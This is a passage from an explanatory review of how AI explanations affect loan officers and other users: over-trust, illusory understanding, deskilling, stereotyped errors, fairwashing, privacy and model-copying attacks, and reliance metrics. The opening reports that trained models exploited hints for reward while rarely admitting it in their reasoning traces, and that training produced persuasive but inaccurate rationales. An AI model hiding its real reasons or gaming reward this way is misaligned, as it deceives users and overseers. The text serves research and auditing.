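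Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model learned little, but unlike in the original set-up, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the experiment's human judging, so nobody knows how persuasive the corrected model would have been.

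The original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, though Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible. A bank could accidentally create a set-up similar to the flawed one. If officers rate rationales before anyone knows which borrowers will repay, and the bank trains its model on those ratings, the model learns what officers find convincing but nothing about who repays.

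Training can also widen the gap between a model's stated and actual reasons. Young reports that, in a study by Chen and colleagues, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

### Can an unfaithful rationale still be useful?

A rationale can contain a good argument even if that argument did not influence the model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat rationales as arguments to assess, not as reports of how the model works. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Their paper does not test this proposal. The gain on logic questions described earlier, where ChatGPT-5's rationales discussed every option, gives it some indirect support.

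Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to contradict the proposal. Both claims can be true if they apply to different decisions. A loan officer judging whether an applicant will repay can check the stated income against a payslip and decide how much the income matters. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused, or a regulator who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes, needs a faithful explanation.

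Readers notice some bad arguments. In the headline experiment, people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation did not logically support its conclusion. But checking an argument's logic won't reveal a false premise or omitted counterevidence, so the officer needs the file as well as the rationale.

Even a sound argument supports only the decision at hand. If a model refuses applicants because of their postcodes but gives sensible reasons, an officer could read a hundred good rationales and still not know how the model will treat the next applicant.

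## How do explanations affect confidence, understanding and skill?

A loan officer who gets every decision right can still learn the wrong things from an AI's explanations. The officer may feel sure of how the model works but be unable to predict its outputs, or may pick up a false belief about borrowers and apply it to loans the model doesn't assess. To find such effects, researchers have to test people's knowledge and skills as well as the decisions they make with the AI's help.

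### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they understand how things work better than they do, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. When people had to explain a device or a natural phenomenon, they lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, probably because people can easily tell whether they know a fact. Other psychologists have since found the illusion in people's understanding of voting and mental disorders.

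To test for it, researchers ask people to rate their understanding, have them apply it, and then ask them to rate it again. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues did this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), using a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each entry shaded red or blue according to its SHAP score. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%.

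Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part online alone. After exploring the table, they described in writing how the model worked, then answered eight questions about what it would predict.

| When people rated their understanding (1 to 7) | With a researcher | By themselves |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
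| After writing their account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People got 2.85 questions right on average with a researcher present and 2.66 alone, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. So they had learned something or already had some idea of what makes a loan risky, but they knew less than they thought.

People discover the original illusion when they try to explain something. In this study, that happened only when a researcher was present, and those people also spent longer on their explanations (10.9 minutes on average, against 6.7 for people working alone). People working alone stayed confident until they saw their scores. A low score on a hard test might lower anyone's self-rating, even if they had understood which factors matter most.

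The explanations account for only part of the overconfidence. People working alone gave a higher rating before seeing any explanation (4.33) than after seeing their results (3.64). Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so the study can't show how much people learned from them.

SHAP scores could easily mislead people in this way. The 17.5 points for low income in the earlier loan example were an average, and an officer who expects the same effect for every applicant will often be wrong. Chromik and colleagues saw people make similar mistakes. Some built rules from a few striking cases, such as a rule about self-employed people in rural areas, and missed that another factor, such as gender, also mattered.

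Later studies, using different procedures, have found the same gap between feeling and performance with other kinds of explanation. In the GPT-4 prediction experiment described earlier and in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, participants became more confident but little or no more accurate. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), researchers altered the input to a system that answers questions about images. Participants struggled to use the system's written explanations to work out what it could and couldn't do.

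### When more detail looks like success

If people judge their understanding by how much they have read, a longer explanation should make them feel they understand more. Anik and Bunt tested this with explanations of training data, which describe where a system's data came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Their 32 participants used short or detailed versions to assess AI systems. Some versions used progressive disclosure, where readers had to click to reveal more text.

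The detailed versions raised trust, perceived fairness and people's sense that they had understood and learned. People preferred them even though they took significantly more mental effort. The average load was moderate, at 3.5 out of 7. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

A company that measured only trust, self-reported understanding and preference would call the detailed version a clear success. Anik and Bunt recommended giving people detail when they reported the experiment, but in a later paper they warned that the detail may have produced an illusion of understanding.

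The experiment can't settle which is right. Anik and Bunt asked people to list each system's strengths and weaknesses and checked whether the lists were accurate, but they consider this a weak test because people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same description. Some of the gain may have been real, since a survey of earlier experiments, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), concludes that information about training data can help people understand a model. The participants also made no consequential decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra trust would have led to mistakes.

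Researchers still often measure only how well people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at charts that explained a model's behaviour, with and without a language model's written explanation of the chart. The text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. A statistical analysis suggested that trust rose partly because people felt they understood more. If so, an illusion of understanding could produce unwarranted trust. The researchers did not test whether people had read the charts correctly.

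### Too much to look at

Extra detail can also draw attention away from the case being judged. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) cites this work as evidence of information overload.

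Suppose a clerk types an applicant's monthly income as $28,000 instead of $2,800, and the model approves a large loan. A loan officer who has only the file and the model's answer may notice that a junior cashier can't earn that much, but one who is busy working out how the model combines a dozen factors may miss it. Anik and Bunt's experiment supports part of this account, because participants needed more effort when they were given more detail. It didn't test whether that effort makes people miss such mistakes, because there were none for the participants to catch.

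Technical training doesn't necessarily help people use explanations well. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists and engineers who used tools for inspecting models. According to Chromik and colleagues, these experts took the tools' charts at face value and did not use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that users typically did not use the tools as the designers had intended. Chromik and colleagues also describe a fraud detection case study in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers prompted them to.

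These observations show that a bank can't assume its data scientists will catch a misleading chart before it reaches the loan officers. The AI students who hoped to debug a robot from its Q-values made a similar mistake. The observations don't show that the experts would have found more faults without the tools.

### Explanations that reduce overconfidence

Explanations can also make people less confident when they have reason to doubt themselves. von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could hand any task over to an AI. Some experts first received an explanation of how the AI made its predictions in general. They became better at judging their own ability, handed over more tasks, and made better choices about which ones to hand over.

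This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the expert. An officer who has always relied on time in the job and learns that the model barely uses it has reason to wonder who is right. The benefit depends on the AI being good at the task. If it isn't, the same doubt could lead an expert to give up decisions they would have made well.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with an AI's advice. People who overestimated their own ability relied on the AI too little. Explanations of the advice did not help them judge themselves better, but a tutorial did. It showed people the right answers and explained why their own choices were wrong. However, people who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial, perhaps because they now thought they were better than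 the AI.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show what made the difference. But von Zahn's explanations and He's tutorial both gave people something to compare with their own reasoning, and the tutorial also told them how well they had done. People need feedback on their performance even when the AI gives no explanations. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), people who used AI on questions from the American law-school admission test scored higher but greatly overestimated their performance.

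### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

People can also keep using what they learned from an explanation after the AI is gone. Bauer and colleagues tested this with 607 online participants in an investment game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a stranger. The player ended up with 20 units if the stranger repaid the loan and nothing otherwise. A player who cares only about money should therefore lend when the chance of repayment is above 50%.

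Players saw ten facts about each stranger, such as how patient or competitive the person was. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, and then decided about the first ten strangers again without the AI. During the middle part, some players saw only the predictions, and others also saw bars showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. This design separates the lasting effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

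While the bars were on screen, they changed how much weight players gave each trait. Compared with predictions alone, they made competitiveness count about 3.4 times as much as it had at first and patience nearly twice as much. The bars showed these two traits as most important. Players had at first relied most on how agreeable a stranger was, which hardly affected the AI's predictions, and the bars cut its weight by 45%. The bars also made players follow the prediction itself less closely, even though players with and without the bars thought the AI about equally accurate. An explanation can therefore make people depend less on an AI's answers while making them weigh information more as the AI does.

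After the AI was removed, players who had seen explanations weighed the traits differently than they had at the start, while those who had seen only predictions weighed them much as before. Some of this change may have been useful learning, because the AI had found its patterns in data on 1,054 real people. But Bauer and colleagues found that people more readily adopted what fitted their existing beliefs, which allowed misconceptions to persist and even build up. A second study tested whether the findings held for experts by having 153 property professionals estimate apartment prices.

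The new beliefs also affected decisions in related areas that the AI had not advised on. Bauer and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a loan officer who learns that a model judges borrowers by how they charge their phones, and then judges a daughter's new boyfriend the same way. A more ordinary risk is that an officer who sees "postcode" beside hundreds of refusals starts to distrust people from those postcodes in other parts of the job.

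A wrong explanation can do lasting harm even when the answer is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sorted buildings by architectural style. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy both with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. Over-reliance can explain only the first drop, because people working alone had no AI to follow. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites earlier research which found that people can learn faulty reasoning from an incorrect explanation of correct advice and keep using it.

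If a model rightly rejects a series of loan applicants because of their debts, but its explanations list recent job changes as the reason, a loan officer may learn to distrust people who change jobs.

### When people learn from explanations

The same process can be useful if the explanation is correct. A new loan officer who learns why certain loans fail will make better decisions when the system is down and will be better able to notice its mistakes. But people often get the right answer from an AI without learning how to find it themselves.

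In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images with an AI's help. Explanations improved their results during the task and made them less uncertain, but did not notably improve their lasting knowledge. The format of the explanation made little or no difference.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people making decisions about nutrition learned when an AI gave them only an explanation and they had to work out the answer themselves. People who also saw the AI's recommendation did not learn, even if they had to choose for themselves first. The AI's help improved both groups' choices. A bank could try the explanation-only approach with trainees by showing them the facts that matter in a file but not the model's decision.

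Another approach is to explain the AI's answer by comparing it with the one the person is likely to have in mind. For example, a loan officer who would probably approve an applicant because of a high income might read why the applicant's debts matter more in this case. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca et al., 2024) compared such explanations with ordinary ones, which argue only for the AI's choice, in a task where participants recommended exercises. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that participants who had seen contrastive explanations did better when they worked alone immediately afterwards. This shows that some explanations teach more than others, but not whether the skill lasts.

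### Skill after the AI is gone

People can do worse after using AI than if they had never used it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading-comprehension tasks. AI help improved results at first, but when those using it lost access after 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

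Trattner describes similar results in other fields. High-school students with unrestricted access to an AI did better than students without it while practising mathematics, but worse in a later test. A tutoring version that guided students towards the answer largely prevented this loss. Programmers randomly assigned to receive AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library. But Karny and colleagues (2024) found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting learning in a task with a series of linked decisions.

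Evidence from longer use also suggests that AI can weaken people's skills, but this evidence is harder to interpret. In a study of several hospitals, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the hospitals introduced an AI, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some or all of the fall.

Performance can fall when the AI is removed even if people have lost no skill. Suppose an officer judges 80% of applications correctly with the AI and 65% without it. The 15-point difference is what the AI contributes now. If a similar officer who practised without AI gets 72% right alone, practising with the AI made the first officer's unaided score 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The first officer may still have improved, for instance from 60%. Trattner recommends measuring both differences, and testing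 people on new cases after a delay.

How people use AI help may matter more than how often they use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had still thought for themselves than to how many times they had asked for help. But people who found the puzzles hard probably asked for more help and thought less productively, so this pattern doesn't prove that asking for help caused the poor results.

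These experiments mostly compare AI help with no help, so they don't show whether explanations make the loss of skill better or worse. An explanation gives people material to learn from, but it can also make them feel they don't need to practise. To separate these effects, researchers would have to include an answer-only condition and then test everyone without the AI.

Designers can reduce one likely cause of skill loss, which is users handing whole tasks over to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving users feedback on how they were using an AI assistant made them less likely to do this. It was harder to get them to perform better afterwards than if they had practised without AI.

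## Who else can explanations harm?

Explanations can harm people who never see them. When a loan officer sees an AI's reasons for its loan decisions, those reasons may affect which refusals the officer questions. They may also let an outsider work out who has borrowed from the bank before. Some of these harms depend on how people react, so testing for them requires an experiment with participants. Others depend only on what the explanation contains, so a bank can test for them using its own model and data.

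### Stereotypes and overruled recommendations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how explanations affect the people a decision is about. They asked 600 people whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies and the same AI recommendations. Six recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a gender stereotype. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

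One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw highlights from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that used words linked to gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so only the explanations differed.

| What people saw with the recommendation | Accuracy | How fair the AI seemed (1 to 5) | Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers |
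|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59.5% | Not asked | 19.3 points |
| Job-related words highlighted | 56.9% | 3.53 | More than 19.3 points |
| Gender-related words highlighted | 58.0% | 2.54 | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the explanations changed who suffered from the mistakes. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Gender-related highlights halved this gap, and job-related highlights widened it.

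In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga notes that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often with gender-related highlights than with job-related ones. The extra overrides were no more accurate, so better error-spotting doesn't explain why the gap shrank. People seem to have suspected gender bias and pushed back against stereotypical recommendations, whether right or wrong. If the AI's mistakes had gone against the stereotype, the same reaction could have widened the gap.

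With job-related highlights, people were less likely to correct the AI when it called a male teacher a professor (p = .011). They also misclassified more female teachers as professors, which goes against the stereotype, but the increase was larger for male teachers. The evidence for some other changes is weaker. For example, the rise in corrections for female professors with gender-related highlights is significant only at the 10% level.

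A bank that looked only at overall accuracy would miss an effect like this. To find it, the bank could give officers past applications whose outcomes it already knows, with and without explanations, and count each kind of mistake separately for men and women. It should not assume that a model is fair just because its explanations never mention gender, since the job-related model made exactly the same mistakes on these biographies as the gender-related one.

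Another approach is to warn people about the bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people without expert training. They made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But the AI's recommendations were balanced across groups, so some of the improvement came from them. Compared with the same kind of recommendations without the chart, adding it improved fairness only marginally.

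The bias figures in the charts were random numbers, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning but not whether an accurate one would help. Its test cases would still be useful to a bank. Daish and colleagues gave the same criminal history to fictional people of different sexes and ethnic groups, with names and ages drawn at random. If a bank's officers consistently treat otherwise identical loan applications differently, the applicants' finances can't be the reason.

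### Unjust decisions and misplaced blame

An explanation could also make an unjust decision easier to accept. In the biography experiment, people rated the AI much fairer when the highlights were job-related, even though its recommendations were the same. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

This is only indirect evidence about accepting injustice. Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask the group without explanations about fairness, so we don't know whether job-related highlights made the AI seem fairer or gender-related ones made it seem less fair. The participants were also judging strangers' biographies and had nothing to lose. A more direct test would give people an unjust refusal in a simulated application, with or without an explanation, and count how many appeal.

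Applicants who do object may blame the wrong party. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can shift blame away from a system's developers in two ways. First, they can shift it towards the algorithm. We usually blame people for acting on bad reasons, so a system that appears to give its reasons may seem like something that can deserve blame.

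Blame may also shift towards the applicant. A counterfactual such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been above $3,000" suggests that the applicant could have prevented the refusal, which is false if they had no realistic way to earn more. Lima and colleagues worry that companies could exploit both effects to avoid responsibility. They also point out that US labour law requires victims of disparate treatment to prove their case, so offering explanations as a way to prove discrimination leaves the burden of proof on people who neither control nor understand the system.

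The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Lima and colleagues cite experiments showing that people blame algorithms for harmful decisions, in some cases about as much as they blame human judges, but these experiments don't show that explanations increase the blame. Researchers could test this by describing the same wrongful loan refusal to two groups and showing only one of them an explanation. Each group would then divide the blame among the developer, the bank, the loan officer, the algorithm and the applicant.

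### An innocent explanation for a discriminatory model

A company can give a discriminatory model an explanation that makes it look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai et al., 2019) named this practice and showed that it is possible. A fairwashed explanation is meant to mislead regulators, courts or the public, rather than to persuade a user to accept a wrong answer.

It exploits the common practice of explaining a complicated model by building a simple one that usually gives the same answers. The simple model's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. Its unfairness, in this study, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. Many simple models may have high fidelity, so a dishonest company can search among them for one with low unfairness.

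Suppose a bank's model decides on 500 men and 500 women, approving 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The bank publishes a short list of rules that agrees with the model in 900 of the 1,000 cases. In the other 100, the rules would approve 50 women the model refused and refuse 50 men the model approved. The rules are therefore 90% faithful to the model, but they approve 50% of each group and so hide the model's 20-point gap.

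When two groups are the same size, each percentage point of lost fidelity can hide up to two percentage points of unfairness. High fidelity is therefore little reassurance unless we also know which group's cases the explanation gets wrong.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on census data, where the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and on criminal records, where it predicted reoffending.

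| Data | Gap between groups in the real model's answers | Gap in the chosen explanation | Fidelity of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the real income model but the least influential in its explanation. The researchers also looked for rules to explain individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, they found a set of rules that gave the same answer and showed no unfairness among similar people.

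A fairwashed explanation is hard to spot by testing it on new people. In the first study, fidelity tended to fall slightly for people outside the original group, which could have been a warning sign. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also justify later unfair decisions, and even work for other models. They suggest measuring the risk by finding the lowest and highest unfairness among all explanations with high fidelity. If that range is wide, whoever picks the explanation can largely decide how fair the model looks.

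A dishonest developer can also change the model itself. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes how Slack and colleagues (2020) modified biased models so that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, produced harmless-looking explanations. Both methods give a model many altered inputs and record how its answers change. These inputs often look unlike real cases, so a model can behave well on them and still discriminate against real applicants.

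Neither trick hides the decisions, so an auditor with access to them and to the real applications can run three checks without human participants. The first compares approval and error rates across groups. The second tests whether the explanation disagrees with the model mostly for one group. The third reruns real applications with only the applicant's gender changed. This last check would miss discrimination through a substitute such as postcode, so it can't replace the first.

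### Choosing among explanations that disagree

A company can choose a convenient explanation instead of building a misleading one. Goethals and colleagues ran several counterfactual methods on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the applicant's bank account, another only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 entries in the file, including sex. The results differ because a refusal can often be reversed in many ways, and each method has its own rule for choosing one.

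A provider could get an explanation that suits it by switching methods, adjusting a method's settings, or rerunning a method that involves chance. Some tools also let the provider choose which features may appear in explanations. If a bank leaves sex off that list, its counterfactuals will never reveal sex discrimination, even if each one is accurate.

Goethals and colleagues give hypothetical examples of what a provider might gain from the explanations it gives. A carmaker could favour explanations that blame a crash on human error over those that point to a design fault. A company that sells advertising could tell job applicants that they lacked a programming skill, then show them an advert for a course.

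A bank could discriminate through its explanations even when its model is fair. It could tell the applicants it prefers that they would be approved for a slightly smaller loan, and tell others who are equally qualified that they would have to double their income. To check for this, an auditor can compare how large and realistic the suggested changes are for similar applicants from different groups.

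To check for selective explanations, the auditor can rerun the bank's method many times, try other reasonable methods and settings, and see how often each reason appears. If sex appears as a reason in most runs but never in the bank's letters, the bank should explain why. Goethals and colleagues recommend requiring providers to disclose their method and settings, which would make it harder to keep changing them. Disagreement between explanations can also help applicants who see several of them, because one may suggest a change they can make.

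### What explanations reveal about past borrowers

Explanations can expose people whose records the bank used to train its model. Suppose the bank trained a model on customers who had been through debt counselling. Anyone who discovers that a neighbour's record was in the training data then knows that the neighbour had debt problems. Finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data is called membership inference.

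Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, explain how a feature attribution can reveal whether a record was in the model's training data. Training adjusts a model until it is confident about the records in that data, so a small change to one of them, such as another $100 of income, makes little difference to the model's output. Other records are more likely to be near the line between approval and refusal, where small changes matter more.

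Some feature attributions report gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each feature. These scores tend to be smaller and more even for records the model trained on than for other records. An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and guess from the spread of the scores whether the model trained on it.

This worked on shopping records and on hospital records from Texas, both with hundreds or thousands of features. It did no better than guessing on census data and a set of diabetes records, which had far fewer features. The models for those two data sets were about as accurate on new records as on their training data. On the shopping data, accuracy was 100% in training and 75% on new records. Such a gap indicates overfitting, which *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies as a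 main cause of membership leaks. The attack also failed on photographs, even though those models were heavily overfitted, because the scores varied too much from image to image.

Shokri and colleagues also tried combining the explanation with the model's predicted probabilities and its error on the record, but this worked no better than using the most informative of the three alone. Explanations may therefore add little risk if an attacker can already see detailed probabilities. They may add more if the service otherwise returns only "approve" or "refuse". The researchers detected no leak from LIME, but they suspect this is because it relies on unnatural inputs, which can also make it less faithful.

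Explanations that show similar examples are riskier because they can reveal training records directly. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that explains an answer by showing the training records that most influenced it. A training record often strongly influences the model's answer about that same record, so an attacker who submits it may get it back in the explanation. The table shows how often this happened.

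| Whose records | With 1 record shown | With 5 shown | With 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data, everyone | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Census data, Black people | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Census data, Asian and Pacific Islander people | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Diabetes data, everyone | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Diabetes data, children aged 10 or under | 61% | 100% | 100% |

A returned record proves that a person's data was used in training, which scores only let an attacker guess. People with unusual records were often at greater risk, but belonging to a minority doesn't always increase the risk, as the figures for Black people in the census data show. The training sets had only 2,000 records, and the children made up 0.2% of the diabetes data, or about four per training set. With larger training sets, a smaller share of people were exposed, but the total number still rose.

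### Measuring the extra leak

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, set out the comparison that a privacy test needs:

extra leak = attack's success with answer and explanation − its success with the answer alone

The attacker must have the same background knowledge and ask the same number of questions in both cases. This gives the privacy test an answer-only condition, and a bank can run the test entirely by computer.

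Many published attacks haven't been tested both with and without explanations. One attack on images had a high success rate, but much of its improvement over earlier attacks remained when only the explanations were removed. The evidence is clearer for an attack on recordings of brain activity, where counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership guesses from 58% to 77%.

Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people. On one set of home-loan data, an attack based on counterfactuals correctly identified 5.13% of training records and wrongly flagged 1% of other records. If 1,000 of 2,000 candidates were in the training data, the attack would flag about 61 people, about 51 of them correctly. With 1,000 training records among 100,000 candidates, it would flag about 1,041 people, still only about 51 correctly. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the same kind of attack did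 little better than guessing.

Explanations can also leak information about the person who receives them. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used people's SHAP-style scores to estimate their private data, on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. An applicant who posts a chart from the bank online could therefore reveal more than the chart seems to show. In other work, explanations helped attackers infer sensitive attributes, of which *DeepLeak* (2026) gives race and gender as examples. This happened even when researchers had removed the attribute from the explanation, because other features were related to it.

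*DeepLeak*, by Oksuz and colleagues, tested 15 explanation methods on images and reports up to 74.9% more membership leakage than earlier attacks had found. It also reports defences that reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Turning explanations off does not remove every risk, because an attacker can sometimes build their own explanations from the model's answers.

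### Copying the model

Explanations can also harm a model's owner by helping a rival copy the model. Suppose a lender's score is two points for each $100 of monthly income plus five for each year in the job. A gradient explanation would reveal both weights in a single answer. If the rival saw only approvals and refusals, it would need many queries to estimate them.

Explanations can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed to copy more complex models. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy of a model that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 questions with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Counterfactuals help because each one shows a point where the decision changes. On census data, 1,000 questions with counterfactuals were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

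Some explanations are less useful to a rival. Pixel-by-pixel explanations of images did not help in one study, and another attack still needed 2.5 million questions with gradients, an eighth of what it needed without them. A bank can measure its own risk by building copies of its model with and without explanations, using the same number of questions, and comparing how often each copy agrees with the original. It should count agreement on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, because a copy can match the model on typical applicants but miss some of its rules.

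Some of what an owner wants to hide doesn't deserve protection. According to an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, explanations could expose trade secrets, but also flawed data and embarrassing practices. The article mentions that Amazon cancelled a plan to use AI in hiring after finding that the models were biased against women. Disclosing that kind of fault helps applicants, even though it may hurt the company.

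### Gaming and real improvement

Applicants can also use explanations to get approved without becoming better borrowers. Lima and colleagues mention that people may exploit explanations and abuse a system, but don't measure how often this happens. An applicant who learns that the bank wants an income of $3,000 could submit a false payslip. Someone who learns that savings matter could borrow money from a relative for a week and show the bank a healthy balance.

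But an applicant could also find better-paid work or save the money, which would make repayment more likely. The hiring example from Goethals and colleagues shows the same difference. When told that their CV lacks the programming language Python, one person might learn it in a course, while another just adds the word to the CV. The first person has become a better candidate, which is the intended effect of the explanation.

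A change therefore counts as gaming if it doesn't affect the outcome the bank is trying to predict. Vulnerability to gaming is partly a fault in the model, since a feature that people can easily fake is not a secure basis for a decision. Before release, a bank can check how an applicant could change each feature, how hard that would be, and whether the change would make them more likely to repay. It could then verify the features that are easy to fake, or leave them out of the model.

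The bank can tell how much gaming occurs only from later repayments. In a small trial, it could randomly choose which refused applicants receive a counterfactual, then follow those who reapply successfully. Suppose 80% of borrowers who earned $3,000 from the start repay their loans. If about 80% of those who reached $3,000 after reading the explanation also repay, most of them probably improved their finances. A rate of 60% would suggest gaming, but people who were once refused may differ in other ways. The bank should therefore also compare them with applicants who reapplied successfully without an explanation.

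## How is over-trust measured?

The most direct way to measure over-trust is to ask people how often they think the AI is right, then subtract how often it is right. If a loan officer thinks the AI is right for 90% of applicants and it is right for 80%, the officer over-trusts it by 10 percentage points.

Many questionnaires ask people how far they agree, from 1 to 7, that they trust the AI's outputs. The answers can show that one group trusts the AI more than another, but not that either group trusts it too much, because a 5 on this scale doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy. To find out whether an explanation leads people into mistakes, researchers also have to look at what people do.

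### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

People have reasons to follow an AI besides believing it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. For example, a loan officer with sixty files to finish by evening may follow a model's recommendations despite doubting them.

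People can also trust an AI without relying on it much. He and colleagues describe an earlier study that used a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Players who thought they knew the task very well reported more trust in an assistant but relied on it less. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. That person's trust score would be high even if the AI had never changed their mind.

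Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty included self-reports, most often a confidence rating (eight studies). Such ratings can help explain why people followed the AI, but they don't measure whether people were right to follow it.

### Counting what people do

Suppose a bank tests an officer on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The officer decides each one alone, sees the model's answer, and decides again. The model is right about 80 applicants and wrong about 20.

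| Model's answer | Officer's first decision | Applications | Officer's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Keeps all 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | Switches on 18, keeps 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Switches on 3, keeps 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps all 8 |

The next table applies five common measures to these decisions. The last column shows how many studies in the review used each one.

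| Measure | Formula | This officer | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 85/100 = 85% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ first decisions that differed from it | 21/36 = 58% | 7 or 8 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers shown | 11/20 = 55% | 13, as "over-reliance" |
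| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 18/24 = 75% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right decisions kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 9/12 = 75% | 9 |

The review's text gives eight studies that used the switch fraction, but its table lists seven. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions (16 studies), which is 83% for this officer. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these three measures are probably more common in the field than the review's counts show.

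The agreement rate is a poor measure of the model's influence. In 64 of the 85 cases where the officer ended up agreeing with the model, the officer had already reached the same decision alone. The switch fraction avoids this problem because it includes only cases where the officer and the model first disagreed. But it counts all switches equally, although 18 of this officer's switches corrected a mistake and three created one.

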